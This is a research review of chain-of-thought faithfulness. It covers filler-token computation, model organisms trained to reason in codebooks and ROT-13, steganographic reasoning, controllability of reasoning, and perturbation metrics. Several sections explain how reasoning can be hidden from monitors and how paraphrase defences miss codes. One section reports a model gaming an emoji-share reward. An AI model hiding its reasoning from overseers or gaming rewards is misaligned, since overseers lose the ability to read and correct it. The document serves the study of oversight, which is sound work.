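To test whether a model could learn to use dots, Pfau and colleagues needed a task that was too hard to answer immediately but easy to split up. In their task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of numbers and has to determine whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the tens digits of the last three numbers (7 + 2 + 1) and their ones digits (5 + 2 + 3) both add up to 10, which ends in zero. The model can use each dot to test a different pair of numbers. One layer adds the pair, the next searches for a third number that makes every digit of the sum zero, and at the answer token the model checks whether the search succeeded at any dot.

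"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter Llama model from scratch on 10 million problems. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the model got 100% right when it produced dots in place of written reasoning. Without dots it got 66%, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes over the data. On lists of six numbers, it could learn the task with or without dots.

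Pfau and colleagues then tested whether the dots held part of the solution. They froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. In a control model, trained on single-digit numbers that a model can handle without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy. This is better evidence of hidden computation than accuracy alone, because it shows that some of the computation happens at the dots.

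The model learned to use the dots only when it had specific training data. Half the examples had dots, and the other half had the sum of every pair written out in a fixed order, which is the algorithm the model would need to run over the dots. A model trained only on dots got about 71% on lists of 14 numbers, no better than answering immediately. Pfau and colleagues also tried written examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning. In eight of nine runs, the model gained nothing from dots. In the ninth it scored above 95%, but it still got 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

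A different filler gave a similar result. In 2SUM-Transform, the model counts pairs that add up to zero, but a random offset disguises each digit and only the last token of the question identifies the offsets. The filler repeated the question. The best of five runs reached 93.6% accuracy with filler, 95.1% with written reasoning and 78.7% with neither.

The earlier commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had done no better on ordinary benchmarks with filler than without it. Pfau and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of training could explain this just as well as a limit of the architecture. They also suggest that ordinary chains of thought are poor training for using filler, since their steps build on one another.

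### Removing the reasoning bit by bit

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) start with a model that already writes out its reasoning steps. They remove some of the steps from the training examples, fine-tune the model until it adapts, and repeat this until only the question and answer remain. Each stage requires the model to do only a little more of the work internally than the one before.

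With this method, GPT-2 Small, a model of about 100 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written steps. Standard training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. Mistral 7B reached over 50% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, also without writing any steps. Training starts with the original working and removes it bit by bit. The removal has to be gradual, but the model doesn't need examples of a parallel algorithm.

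Sheffield and colleagues point out that this kind of training fits several steps into one forward pass without making the pass any deeper. It also produces a different model organism from Pfau and colleagues' model, which performs worse when its dots are deleted. A model that has completed Deng and colleagues' training schedule needs no text at all. If it wrote some anyway, deleting the text couldn't distinguish it from a post-hoc model.

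### Reasoning about the wrong puzzle

Liu and colleagues train their internalised model organism on correct answers paired with worked solutions to a different puzzle. Questions about swapping 0s and 1s come with reasoning about dates, and questions about islands come with reasoning about swaps. In the main text, Calendar Arithmetic questions come with reasoning about islands, but the appendix lists different filler reasoning for them.

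The prompt gives the model a puzzle and then instructs it to write reasoning about an unrelated task. The target response contains that reasoning, followed by the answer to the puzzle. Like the post-hoc organism, the model is following an instruction and did not start writing empty text by itself.

The training loss covers both the filler and the answer. The filler, a worked solution to the wrong puzzle, may run to hundreds of tokens, while the answer takes only a few. Unless the loss gives the answer extra weight, training mostly teaches the model to write the filler rather than to solve the right puzzle while writing it.

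The filler is also harder to write than dots, because the model has to produce plausible text about counting business days while it works on a string of 0s and 1s. Pfau and colleagues expect any text to work as filler as long as writing it takes little computation, since the hidden work needs spare capacity in the activations.

This recipe trains the model to produce irrelevant text and a correct answer, but the model can easily learn to produce the text without internalising the reasoning needed for the answer. The organism is therefore valid only if its accuracy stays above what the model would get with no reasoning. If accuracy falls to that level, the model has stopped solving the puzzle, and there is no hidden reasoning for a metric to detect.

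Liu and colleagues report the organism's accuracy at each checkpoint, shown here next to the no-reasoning accuracy from their task selection and the healthy control's final accuracy:

| Task | No reasoning (Qwen3-4B) | Step 0 | Step 14 | Step 30 | Step 46 | Step 62 | Control, step 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Alternation | 18% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Calendar Arithmetic | 15% | 90% | 93% | 16% | 14% | 11% | 91% |
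| Largest Island | 18% | 92% | 92% | 58% | 52% | 48% | 99% |

The organism fails on Calendar Arithmetic. Its accuracy drops from 93% to 16% between steps 14 and 30, about what Qwen3-4B gets without reasoning, and never recovers. After that, a metric could correctly show that the content of the text makes no difference to the answer (the property that substantivity measures), but this wouldn't be evidence that the metric can detect hidden reasoning.

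Largest Island is a partial success at best. The 48% accuracy is well above 18%, but the 18% comes from a different model without fine-tuning. Training on 5,000 correct answers may improve a model's guesses, and some grids are easy. For example, if a grid has only one island, counting the 1s gives the right answer. A fairer comparison would be OLMo-3-7B-Think fine-tuned on the same questions and answers with no text in between.

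OLMo's accuracy before training is oddly high. It got 90% or more on every task at step 0, even though the prompt presumably already asked for irrelevant reasoning. It may have ignored that instruction and worked on the actual puzzle, as a reasoning model easily might. The sudden drop on Calendar Arithmetic would then mark the point at which it started to comply. Alternatively, OLMo could solve these puzzles while writing about something else from the start, but the drop makes this unlikely for Calendar Arithmetic.

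The same question matters most on Binary Alternation, the only task on which the organism stays accurate. The puzzle suits hidden computation because most of the work is counting, which a transformer can do in parallel. But any responses that still contain real working on the string aren't internalised. The example of off-topic text that Liu and colleagues print comes from Largest Island, so it doesn't show whether the Binary Alternation responses contain such working. Even if all the text is off-topic, a fine-tuned model might count well enough to answer immediately, without needing the text.

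Accuracy fell much further on dates than on finding the largest island, though the theory would have predicted the opposite. Finding the largest island means working out which cells connect to which, and Pfau and colleagues list graph connectivity among the problems beyond TC⁰. The grids are finite, so the theory doesn't rule out solving them in one pass, and the training is a more likely cause of the failures than the architecture. Half the training examples for Pfau and colleagues' model wrote out the parallel algorithm, and Deng and colleagues' model kept part of its working until late in training. Liu and colleagues' model had none of its relevant working from the first example onward, and had 5,000 examples per task to adapt. It started out far more capable than either of the small models, but it may still need a more gradual schedule, such as replacing the real working with filler a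 few lines at a time and stopping whenever accuracy falls.

A model writing off-topic text could also be reasoning in a code. A row of dots can't encode anything about the question because it is the same for every question, but a model writing about business days chooses which dates to write. If its choices depended on the string of 0s and 1s, later passes could use the dates as notes, and the text would look just as irrelevant.

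## Training a model to reason in a code

A model that reasons in a code writes out its reasoning in a form that people can't read directly. Researchers can build one by translating correct reasoning with a fixed rule and training a model on the result. They can then translate the model's text back and read it, which they can't do with internalised reasoning because it leaves no text to examine. They still need to check that the model uses the encoded text to reach its answer.

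### Open codes and hidden ones

A code can be obvious or concealed. An overseer can't follow lines of "ko pa pa ko", but can see at once that something is odd. Steganographic reasoning looks innocuous. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, define it as reasoning about one subject in a text that appears to be about another. They distinguish it from steganographic messaging, in which a model only hides information it already has. To reason steganographically, a model would have to hide an intermediate result, read it back and compute the next one from it. Schulz and colleagues found this much harder for models to learn than openly encoded reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning in that model.

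Some models produce illegible reasoning without being trained to do so. According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then give a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. The illegible text may be a code carrying information that the model uses, or it may be noise.

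The training data that Liu and colleagues call "steganographic" is openly encoded by the definition above, because no reader would mistake it for ordinary prose.

### A codebook for each puzzle

To make this data, Liu and colleagues start with a worked solution that leads to the right answer. A program then replaces every word on a fixed list with its code word. The list for Binary Alternation, the swapping puzzle, has 30 entries. Besides replacing the digits, the program changes "binary" to "toggle", "string" to "series", "alternating" to "oscillating", "pattern" to "formula", "position" to "location", "minimum" to "tiniest" and "swap" to "flip".

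Suppose the string is 0110. The plain line below is a made-up solution, and the encoded line applies the codebook to it:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | The binary string is 0 1 1 0. The alternating pattern 0 1 0 1 differs at position 3 and position 4, so the minimum is 1 swap. |
| Encoded | The toggle series is ko pa pa ko. The oscillating formula ko pa ko pa differs at location mu and location te, so the tiniest is pa flip. |

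The other two puzzles have their own codebooks. Calendar Arithmetic uses astronomical terms, so "2 business days after Friday is Tuesday" would become "moon ledger-orbits after flare-day is tide-day". In Largest Island, an island is called a "reef", its area is called a "reef-span", and the digits are named after sea creatures, from "plankton" for 0 to "kraken" for 9.

These codes are weak because the grammar is still English and each code word always stands for the same thing. A reader who had the question could work out what "ko" and "pa" mean from the first sentence, which only restates the string.

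Liu and colleagues give the model the full codebook, an example of encoded reasoning and then the question, both in training and when they sample responses to score. As with their other organisms, the model is following an instruction, and it doesn't have to invent or remember a code. Because the codebook is in the prompt, a monitor would have to work out the code only if it saw the reasoning without the rest of the conversation.

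An encoded chain of thought may also be entirely faithful. If the model really does compare the two strings and count the mismatches, the encoded line above describes that process correctly, though it is illegible until someone translates it. If a metric flags this organism, for instance by rewording the text, the result is useful evidence that the answer depends on a code, but it doesn't show that the model misreported its reasoning.

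### How much accuracy survived the code

The encoded organism kept most of its accuracy on two puzzles and lost much of it on the third. The last two columns give the final accuracy of the healthy control and of the internalised organism, which wrote about an unrelated puzzle:

| Task | Step 0 | Step 14 | Step 30 | Step 46 | Step 62 | Control, step 62 | Internalised, step 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
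| Binary Alternation | 92% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Calendar Arithmetic | 85% | 89% | 85% | 84% | 87% | 91% | 11% |
| Largest Island | 96% | 87% | 80% | 74% | 61% | 99% | 48% |

Liu and colleagues hold out 100 examples per task for validation. If the accuracies come from those examples, gaps of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

Calendar Arithmetic provides the strongest evidence that the model uses its encoded reasoning. The model scored 87% with encoded reasoning, while its counterpart that wrote about something else scored 11%. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoded text, but the gap would be hard to explain if that text had no effect.

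On Binary Alternation, the same comparison gives 98% for irrelevant text and 94% for encoded text. High accuracy therefore can't show that the model was reading its own syllables. It may have been counting the 1s internally, with the encoded solution as a by-product. (The supposedly irrelevant text may also have contained real working, in which case the comparison says little either way.)

The score on Largest Island fell by 35 points, leaving the encoded model only 13 points above the one that wrote irrelevant text. The grids are a more likely cause than the size of the codebook, which has about 50 entries, compared with more than 60 in the calendar codebook. To work through a grid, the model has to name many cells by row and column. This codebook replaces each digit in those coordinates with a fish or other sea creature, so one wrong creature puts a cell in the wrong place.

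The encoded response that Liu and colleagues print for Largest Island contains slips of this sort. Translated back, it has a 2 and a 3 where the grid, which contains only 0s and 1s, has two 1s. The model's final answer is still right. The model may have corrected for the slip, or its answer may not have come from that part of the text. One example isn't enough to tell which happened, but it shows why accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model's answer depends on its encoded text.

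### A model that thinks in ROT-13

Fang and Marks (2025, *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*) built a model organism that uses a full cipher, ROT-13, and needs no key in the prompt. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". Applying it a second time restores the original because the alphabet has 26 letters.

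Fang and Marks first tried prompting several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, to reason in ROT-13, but none could do so legibly, even about the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but they wanted to examine the model's internals and its weights aren't public.

They therefore fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. They recorded the model's own responses to 100,000 short prompts from real chatbot conversations, then converted the reasoning in each response to ROT-13 and left the final answer in English. After they dropped responses whose reasoning had no Latin letters to convert, 85,500 remained. They trained the model on these for two passes, using LoRA at rank 8, the same rank that Liu and colleagues used.

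The cipher increases the number of tokens in the text. A common English word such as "California" is often a single token, while its encoded form, "Pnyvsbeavn", has to be split into several. Fang and Marks cut the converted responses off at 2,048 tokens, so some training examples end partway through.

To see whether the model could still reason, Fang and Marks wrote 50 questions that each need two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it can answer Sacramento. Fang and Marks translated the reasoning back into English and searched it for the two names. They found the right person in 36 of 49 transcripts (73.5%) and the right state in 41 (83.7%). The model's final answer was correct on 72% of the questions.

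The search allowed for misspellings. The model often made typos in its cipher, but they didn't seem to affect its accuracy.

The answer key contains mistakes, which probably lower the scores because some correct answers are marked wrong. Fang and Marks wrote the first five questions by hand and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate the rest. The key lists New York as the birthplace of the physician Elizabeth Blackwell and Georgia as the birthplace of the diplomat Ralph Bunche, but Blackwell was born in England and Bunche in Detroit.

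It is less clear whether the model needed its ciphered text. Its final answers depended more on a close match to the state's name than to the person's, which is what we would expect if it read the state from the text and then recalled the capital. But Fang and Marks don't compare these results with the same model answering immediately. A 70-billion-parameter model may well know where Mark Twain was born, and the capital of Missouri, without writing anything down. Fang and Marks were studying decoding, which only requires the text to be in code. To test a faithfulness metric, we would also want to know that the model's answer depends on that text.

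### English in the middle layers

Fang and Marks asked whether someone who didn't know the cipher could recover the reasoning from the network's activations. Their main tool was the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

A transformer chooses its next token by taking the activations at the last layer and multiplying them by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer. If h is the list of activations at some layer and U is the unembedding matrix, the lens computes

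p = softmax(U · norm(h)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before the last step. The result is roughly what the model would have written if it had stopped at that layer.

In the ROT-13 model, the lens showed English. While the model was writing the ciphered form of "Roosevelt", the most likely token in the middle-to-late layers tended to be "Roosevelt" or part of it. For every word of the ciphered reasoning, Fang and Marks calculated the probability the lens gave its English translation, then averaged this over all 50 questions. The average peaked near layer 58 of 80. The remaining layers presumably convert the English into cipher.

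Fang and Marks then built a pipeline to recover whole transcripts:

1. Apply the logit lens at each token of the ciphered reasoning, and drop repeated words.
2. Give the resulting string of words to a small Llama model, described to it as a corrupted transcript, and ask for a legible version.
3. Have a larger Llama model compare this with the true reasoning and grade the similarity from 0 to 10.

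Fang and Marks use the cipher only for grading, where they need the true text to compare against, and not for decoding. Layer 58 produced much better transcripts than layer 40, where the lens gave mostly fragments. Averaging over several neighbouring layers barely helped. The biggest improvement came from keeping only the tokens that the lens scored above a threshold. On the question about the president in 1905, this left strings such as "question was Roosevelt next now next need find out where Roosevelt was born", which a person can follow without corrections.

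The repair step can introduce errors. One question is about the secretary of state in 2009, and the model's ciphered reasoning names only Hillary Clinton. The lens picked up the fragment "Cond" several times. The small Llama model expanded it to Condoleezza Rice, Clinton's predecessor, and wrote that Rice had been secretary of state "during that time". The fragment may be noise, or it may be a trace of a second candidate that the network represented but never wrote down. In the second case, even a perfect translation of the cipher would leave out something the activations held. The pipeline can't distinguish the two cases, and its grader would mark both as errors.

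A separate experiment also suggests that the model represents ciphered text much like English. Fang and Marks recorded the model's activations for a name such as "Sally Ride" in plain English and subtracted its activations for random words. They compared the result with the activations at each point in the ciphered reasoning. The match was strongest where the ciphered text was about that person, and clearest around layer 20.

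Fang and Marks caution that their training method may have made decoding easier. The add-on was small and the training examples were translations of the model's own English responses, so the easiest way for the network to fit them may have been to leave its English reasoning largely unchanged and encipher the words just before output. Fang and Marks expect that encoded reasoning in real systems would more likely come from reinforcement learning, which could produce a more complex code with no word-for-word equivalent in English. The activations behind such a code might not resemble English at all, in which case the lens would reveal little.

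The same worry applies to the codebook organism, which also uses a rank-8 adapter and word-for-word translations, with far less training data. Both organisms may reason in English and translate the result into code. Their answers could still depend on the coded text, since the models can translate it back as they read it.

### Translating a cipher and thinking in it

ROT-13 was a favourable choice because people have used it online for decades to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so language models see a lot of it in training. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) tested 28 ciphers. For each one, they prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to reason in it and measured their accuracy on maths problems.

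Models could often understand ciphers that they couldn't reason in. A model might accurately translate ciphered text into English but do much worse at maths when it had to write its working in the same cipher. Even frontier models struggled with lesser-known ciphers, though they reasoned accurately in ROT-13. The ability to reason in a cipher correlated with how common the cipher is in pretraining data, and improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data.

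Understanding a code is a poor test of whether a model can reason in it. A model that can translate "pa ko pa" has learned what the syllables mean, but it may still be unable to carry out a calculation in them. Accuracy on the task is a better sign, provided the model can't do the task without writing out its working.

The codebooks are probably only an apparent exception, because they require so little. A cipher such as ROT-13 changes every word, while a codebook changes a few dozen, all listed in the prompt. The organism therefore reasons in English with some substitutions, on puzzles of a single type. This would explain how it scored 94% and 87% on two of the three puzzles with only 5,000 examples per puzzle, even though the codebooks were invented and so don't appear in pretraining data.

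A more demanding model organism, with an obscure cipher and no key, would probably lose accuracy. If the cipher became so hard that the model could no longer use what it wrote, the text would be filler and the model would no longer be an organism of encoded reasoning. A metric that showed no dependence on the code would then be correct.

### Teaching models to control the form of their reasoning

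Fang and Marks had to use fine-tuning because open models didn't reason in ROT-13 when asked to. Reasoning models have generally been poor at following instructions about their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduces a test of this, CoT-Control, with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The score, called controllability, is the share of responses whose reasoning follows the instruction.

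Across 13 models, controllability scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but continued to fail. Larger models scored somewhat higher, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced compliance. In one OLMo 3 model, controllability fell more than tenfold during this training.

Liu and colleagues started from a reasoning model of the same family. Before fine-tuning, it got 96% on Largest Island with the codebook in its prompt, most likely because it ignored much of the codebook and reasoned in plain English. If so, accuracy fell to 61% because the model learned to use the code. Liu and colleagues plot accuracy at each checkpoint but not how closely the responses follow the code, so the model may also have done some of its reasoning in plain English when it scored 94% on Binary Alternation.

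A small amount of training can change how well models follow instructions about their reasoning. In a study published by METR in April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. The method resembled the one used for the encoded organisms. Each model first answered a prompt normally, and the researcher then edited its reasoning to fit an instruction, for example by putting it all in capitals, removing the commas or translating it into another language.

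After training on 240 examples, average compliance on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The training instructions came from a different test, ReasonIF, but one of them, to write in capitals, is also in CoT-Control. Leaving it out reduced the average gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points, so most of the gain was on instructions that the models hadn't been trained on.

Nishimura-Gasparian takes this as a sign that the ability was already latent in the models, since 240 examples are few for teaching a new skill. Frontier developers are unlikely to train for controllability directly, but the study suggests that it could increase by accident. It rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 15.4% in GPT-5.2, and OpenAI seemed at least slightly unsure why. The study doesn't show that more controllable models are harder to monitor.

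Scores have since risen much further. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Forkast reports scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. Researchers may soon be able to get an encoded organism from a frontier model by prompting alone, though they would also need its token probabilities to compute metrics like those of Liu and colleagues.

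A model can follow an instruction about the form of its reasoning more easily than it can reason in that form. One CoT-Control instruction asks the model to put "meow" between the words of its reasoning. The original GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about doing this but never started. In the printed example, the fine-tuned version inserted the meows, but its reasoning became incoherent. Overall, training had a mixed effect on accuracy.

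### Rewarding a model for using emojis

Researchers supplied the code in all the organisms so far. With reinforcement learning, a model might develop its own, which would be closer to the case that worries Fang and Marks. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* reports an attempt to do this in a one-week final project at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

They first had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without any further training, solve school maths problems while reasoning only in emojis, which they enforced by blocking every other token. The model did better than with no reasoning. They found few signs that the emojis stood for parts of the problem, apart from a handful of hand-picked transcripts. Their best guess is that almost any string of characters lets the network do some extra computation, as rows of dots can.

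The participants then trained the same model with reinforcement learning. They rewarded only correct answers, and the reward grew with the share of emojis in the model's reasoning. They hoped it would learn to translate the problems, for example by writing five apple emojis for five apples. Instead, it learned to repeat long runs of the emojis that appeared in the prompt's example.

The reward explains much of this, because a meaningless run of emojis earned as much as a meaningful one if the answer was right. The participants had also chosen easy maths problems so that the model would be right often enough to learn from its rewards. The model can answer easy problems without writing out any reasoning, so it gains nothing by putting information into the emojis. On harder problems it would need a code, but it would earn rewards too rarely to find one.

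A second run rewarded short reasoning, a pressure that developers may apply anyway to save money. The model shortened people's names to single letters, and used other letters or symbols when two names began with the same letter. It also did this on a different set of questions. The participants don't count this as encoded reasoning, because a reader can still tell what each letter stands for.

The model that abbreviates its reasoning is probably a better example of a code than the emoji model, even though its text is easy to follow and nobody can read the emojis. The abbreviated text still contains the reasoning steps. The emojis probably contain no information, so the emoji model is closer to one that writes rows of dots.

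## Measuring faithfulness by altering the written reasoning

Since reading a chain of thought rarely shows whether the model used it, most metrics alter the text and measure the effect on the answer.

### Four interventions and what they were for

Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model in four ways. They designed each alteration to test for a particular kind of unfaithfulness, and didn't treat passing any single test as proof of faithfulness.

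One test for post-hoc reasoning cuts the text off after each sentence and asks the model for its final answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence out of five, it probably reached its conclusion before writing the other four. The score for each task is the area above a curve that plots how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning against how much of the reasoning it had seen. A larger area means that cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more often. The area was 0.44 on the algebra problems of AQuA and 0.02 on ARC Easy.

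Inserting a mistake into the written reasoning tests for the same failure. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. A second model then changed the 24% to 20%, and the first model continued from the altered text and got 6%. Its final answer also depended on the altered text, since it picked 4.67% because 6% wasn't among the options.

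These two tests ranked the tasks in nearly the same order, but that order had little relation to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. A chain of thought can evidently change a model's answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers to its questions depended on the written reasoning more than those for any other task except AQuA.

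Replacing the written reasoning with filler tests whether its benefit comes from the extra computation that any text allows. Lanham and colleagues used rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had sampled for a question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on two, possibly because the model had never seen such input in training.

Paraphrasing tests whether the model encodes information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model wrote the rest. The paraphraser didn't see the question, so it was unlikely to add its own solution. Accuracy hardly changed. They didn't reword the whole text because its last sentences almost always state the answer, and a paraphrase that repeated the answer would give it to the model.

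Later work has mostly refined these tests. For example, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) inserts mistakes by adding small random offsets to the numbers in a step, and calls the step "decorative" if this barely affects the answer.

### How much can survive a paraphrase

A paraphrasing test is only as good as the paraphraser. If hidden information survives the rewording, a model that reasons in code will pass.

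Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, first showed that a model could learn a small code. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to agree with a user's politics. The model had to infer these from a remark about liking or disliking the president elected when the user was a certain age, and working out the election year takes a step of arithmetic. They assigned each of 18 possible years its own bland opening sentence, such as "To determine my opinion, I will consider various factors" for 1952. The model learned to open with the right sentence and use it to choose its answer. It matched the user's beliefs 80% of the time, against 54% when it answered directly. A model trained to start with one of the sentences at random did no better than answering directly, so the benefit came from the code, not the extra words.

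To measure how much hidden information a paraphrase removes, the researchers wrote the hiding schemes themselves, with help from language models, and expected these to be stronger than anything a model of the time would invent. A scheme hides a random string of bits in an answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewords the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string. If the decoder recovers a string of *n* bits in a fraction *f* of cases and gets nothing otherwise, the answer carries roughly *f* × *n* bits. A 30-bit string that is recovered one time in twenty therefore counts as at most 1.5 bits.

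Some schemes could hide many bits without noticeably worsening the answer. After paraphrasing, almost all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This result depends on the paraphraser seeing the question and keeping only what is relevant to it, and on a separate check that penalises answers that look abnormal. In one scheme, the model began by stating its age, with each age standing for a different message. A paraphraser that knows the question can drop the age.

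At three bits per kilobyte, about 170 words can encode one of eight possibilities. That is far too little to encode the working for one of Liu and colleagues' puzzles. But the answer to the swapping puzzle is a small number, so a solution of a few hundred words could in principle encode the answer in a way that survives paraphrasing.

Roger and Greenblatt also describe cases where paraphrasing fails. The paraphraser has to be weaker than the model it checks, or it might decipher the code and preserve it. A weak paraphraser may flag a large prime number as a possible message but be unable to find another prime to replace it. In a program, it may be unable to determine whether two function calls can safely be swapped. It also can't distinguish made-up acronyms from real ones.

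The codebook organism might cause the same problem. A paraphraser without the codebook may copy "ko pa pa ko" unchanged, as if it were a name, so the code would survive and the test would miss it. The test could also flag a model that hides nothing. On a set of open-ended instructions, paraphrasing lowered the rated quality of ordinary answers by 8%, although they contained no hidden content.

### Necessity, paraphrasability and substantivity

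Liu and colleagues base their metrics on the probability of the answer the model gave, whether or not that answer is correct.

Let *p* be the probability after the original text and *p*′ the probability after the altered one. All three scores use the negative logarithms of these,

L = −log *p* and L′ = −log *p*′.

L is zero when the model is certain of the answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. An alteration that hurts the answer makes L′ larger than L. The scores divide the difference between the two by their sum, which keeps them between −1 and 1:

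| Metric | What happens to the reasoning | Score | Healthy | Post-hoc | Internalised | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removed | (L′ − L) / (L′ + L) | Positive | Zero | Positive | Positive |
| Paraphrasability | Reworded | (L − L′) / (L′ + L) | Zero | No prediction | Zero | Negative |
| Substantivity | Replaced with irrelevant text | (L′ − L) / (L′ + L) | Positive | No prediction | Zero | Positive |

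The last four columns give the sign Liu and colleagues expect for each kind of model. Paraphrasability's numerator is reversed so that a higher score is healthier on all three metrics.

To test necessity, they tell the model not to write any reasoning between its thinking tags. To test paraphrasability, they ask GPT-4o-mini to reword the reasoning once, keeping the meaning and roughly the same number of words. They got similar scores when they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to paraphrase instead.

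To measure substantivity, they replace the reasoning with a solution to a different puzzle that has the same number of tokens. The model then gets as many passes through its layers as before, and only the content differs. This improves on replacing it with rows of dots, which differ from ordinary reasoning in form as well as content.

The scores are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues reword the whole chain of thought, which Lanham and colleagues had avoided. If the text ends with "so the answer is 2", the paraphrase will probably end that way too, and the model can copy the 2 even if the rewording has ruined everything before it. A paraphrasability near zero may therefore show only that the paraphrase kept the answer.

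The other is that two of the interventions change the prompt along with the text. To compute substantivity, the researchers give every organism the internalised organism's prompt, which asks for reasoning about an unrelated task and, as they describe it, doesn't contain the answer. The post-hoc organism therefore loses both its reasoning and the answer it was given, and either loss could cause a fall in probability.

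### What the scores exaggerate

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with its reasoning and 0.1 without. Then L is 0.105 and L′ is 2.303, using natural logarithms, and

necessity = (2.303 − 0.105) / (2.303 + 0.105) ≈ 0.91.

That score is high, as expected for a large effect, but other cases are less intuitive. Here is the score for several changes in probability, next to the plain difference L′ − L. For a paraphrase, the score has the same size but a minus sign.

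| Probability before and after | L | L′ | Score | L′ − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.91 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 → 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.511 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.511 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.54 | 1.61 |
| 0.9999 → 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.33 | 0.0001 |

A paraphrase that lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 scores −0.66, almost the same as one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 (−0.67), even though the first makes the answer doubtful and the second barely affects it. Removing the reasoning scores higher if the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 than if it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although the model would usually give a different answer only in the second case.

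This happens because the score depends only on *r*, the ratio of L′ to L, and equals (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1). When the model is nearly certain, L is close to the probability of giving some other answer. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 raises that probability from 1% to 5%, so *r* is about 5, roughly the same as for a fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The score therefore exaggerates small changes when the model is confident. In the last row, a change of one in ten thousand counts as a moderate effect.

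The post-hoc organism is likely to be in this range. Because its prompt contains the correct answer, it should assign that answer a probability close to 1 with or without written reasoning. Its necessity should be zero, but tiny fluctuations could push it well above or below that. Fine-tuning can also make a model more confident, which would change its scores even if it depended on its reasoning as much as before.

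*LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to reason more faithfully, instead uses L′ − L alone to measure the effect of changing a reasoning step. The difference clearly separates the two paraphrases, at 0.41 and 0.04. But it has no upper limit, and it tends to be larger for longer answers, such as a date rather than a single digit, because the logarithms of the token probabilities add up. Dividing by the sum largely removes this effect of length, which is a reasonable argument for the ratio. Reporting the original probabilities alongside the score would avoid most of the confusion.

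### When the altered text is the problem

Unfamiliar input is a problem for all of these metrics. The model usually would not have written the altered chain of thought itself, so a changed answer may be weak evidence of how it uses its ordinary reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their scores, and more for some models than for others.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found that the error can also go the other way. They worked at Brown University with GPT-OSS-20B and had it add pairs of three-digit numbers. Its reasoning followed much the same pattern each time, so they turned the pattern into a template and filled it in for 256 additions. For 111 + 435, the central part reads

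111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

They then changed one number and looked at what the model wrote next. If the second 511 becomes 611, a model that relies on the text should continue with 641 instead of 541. Across five such steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

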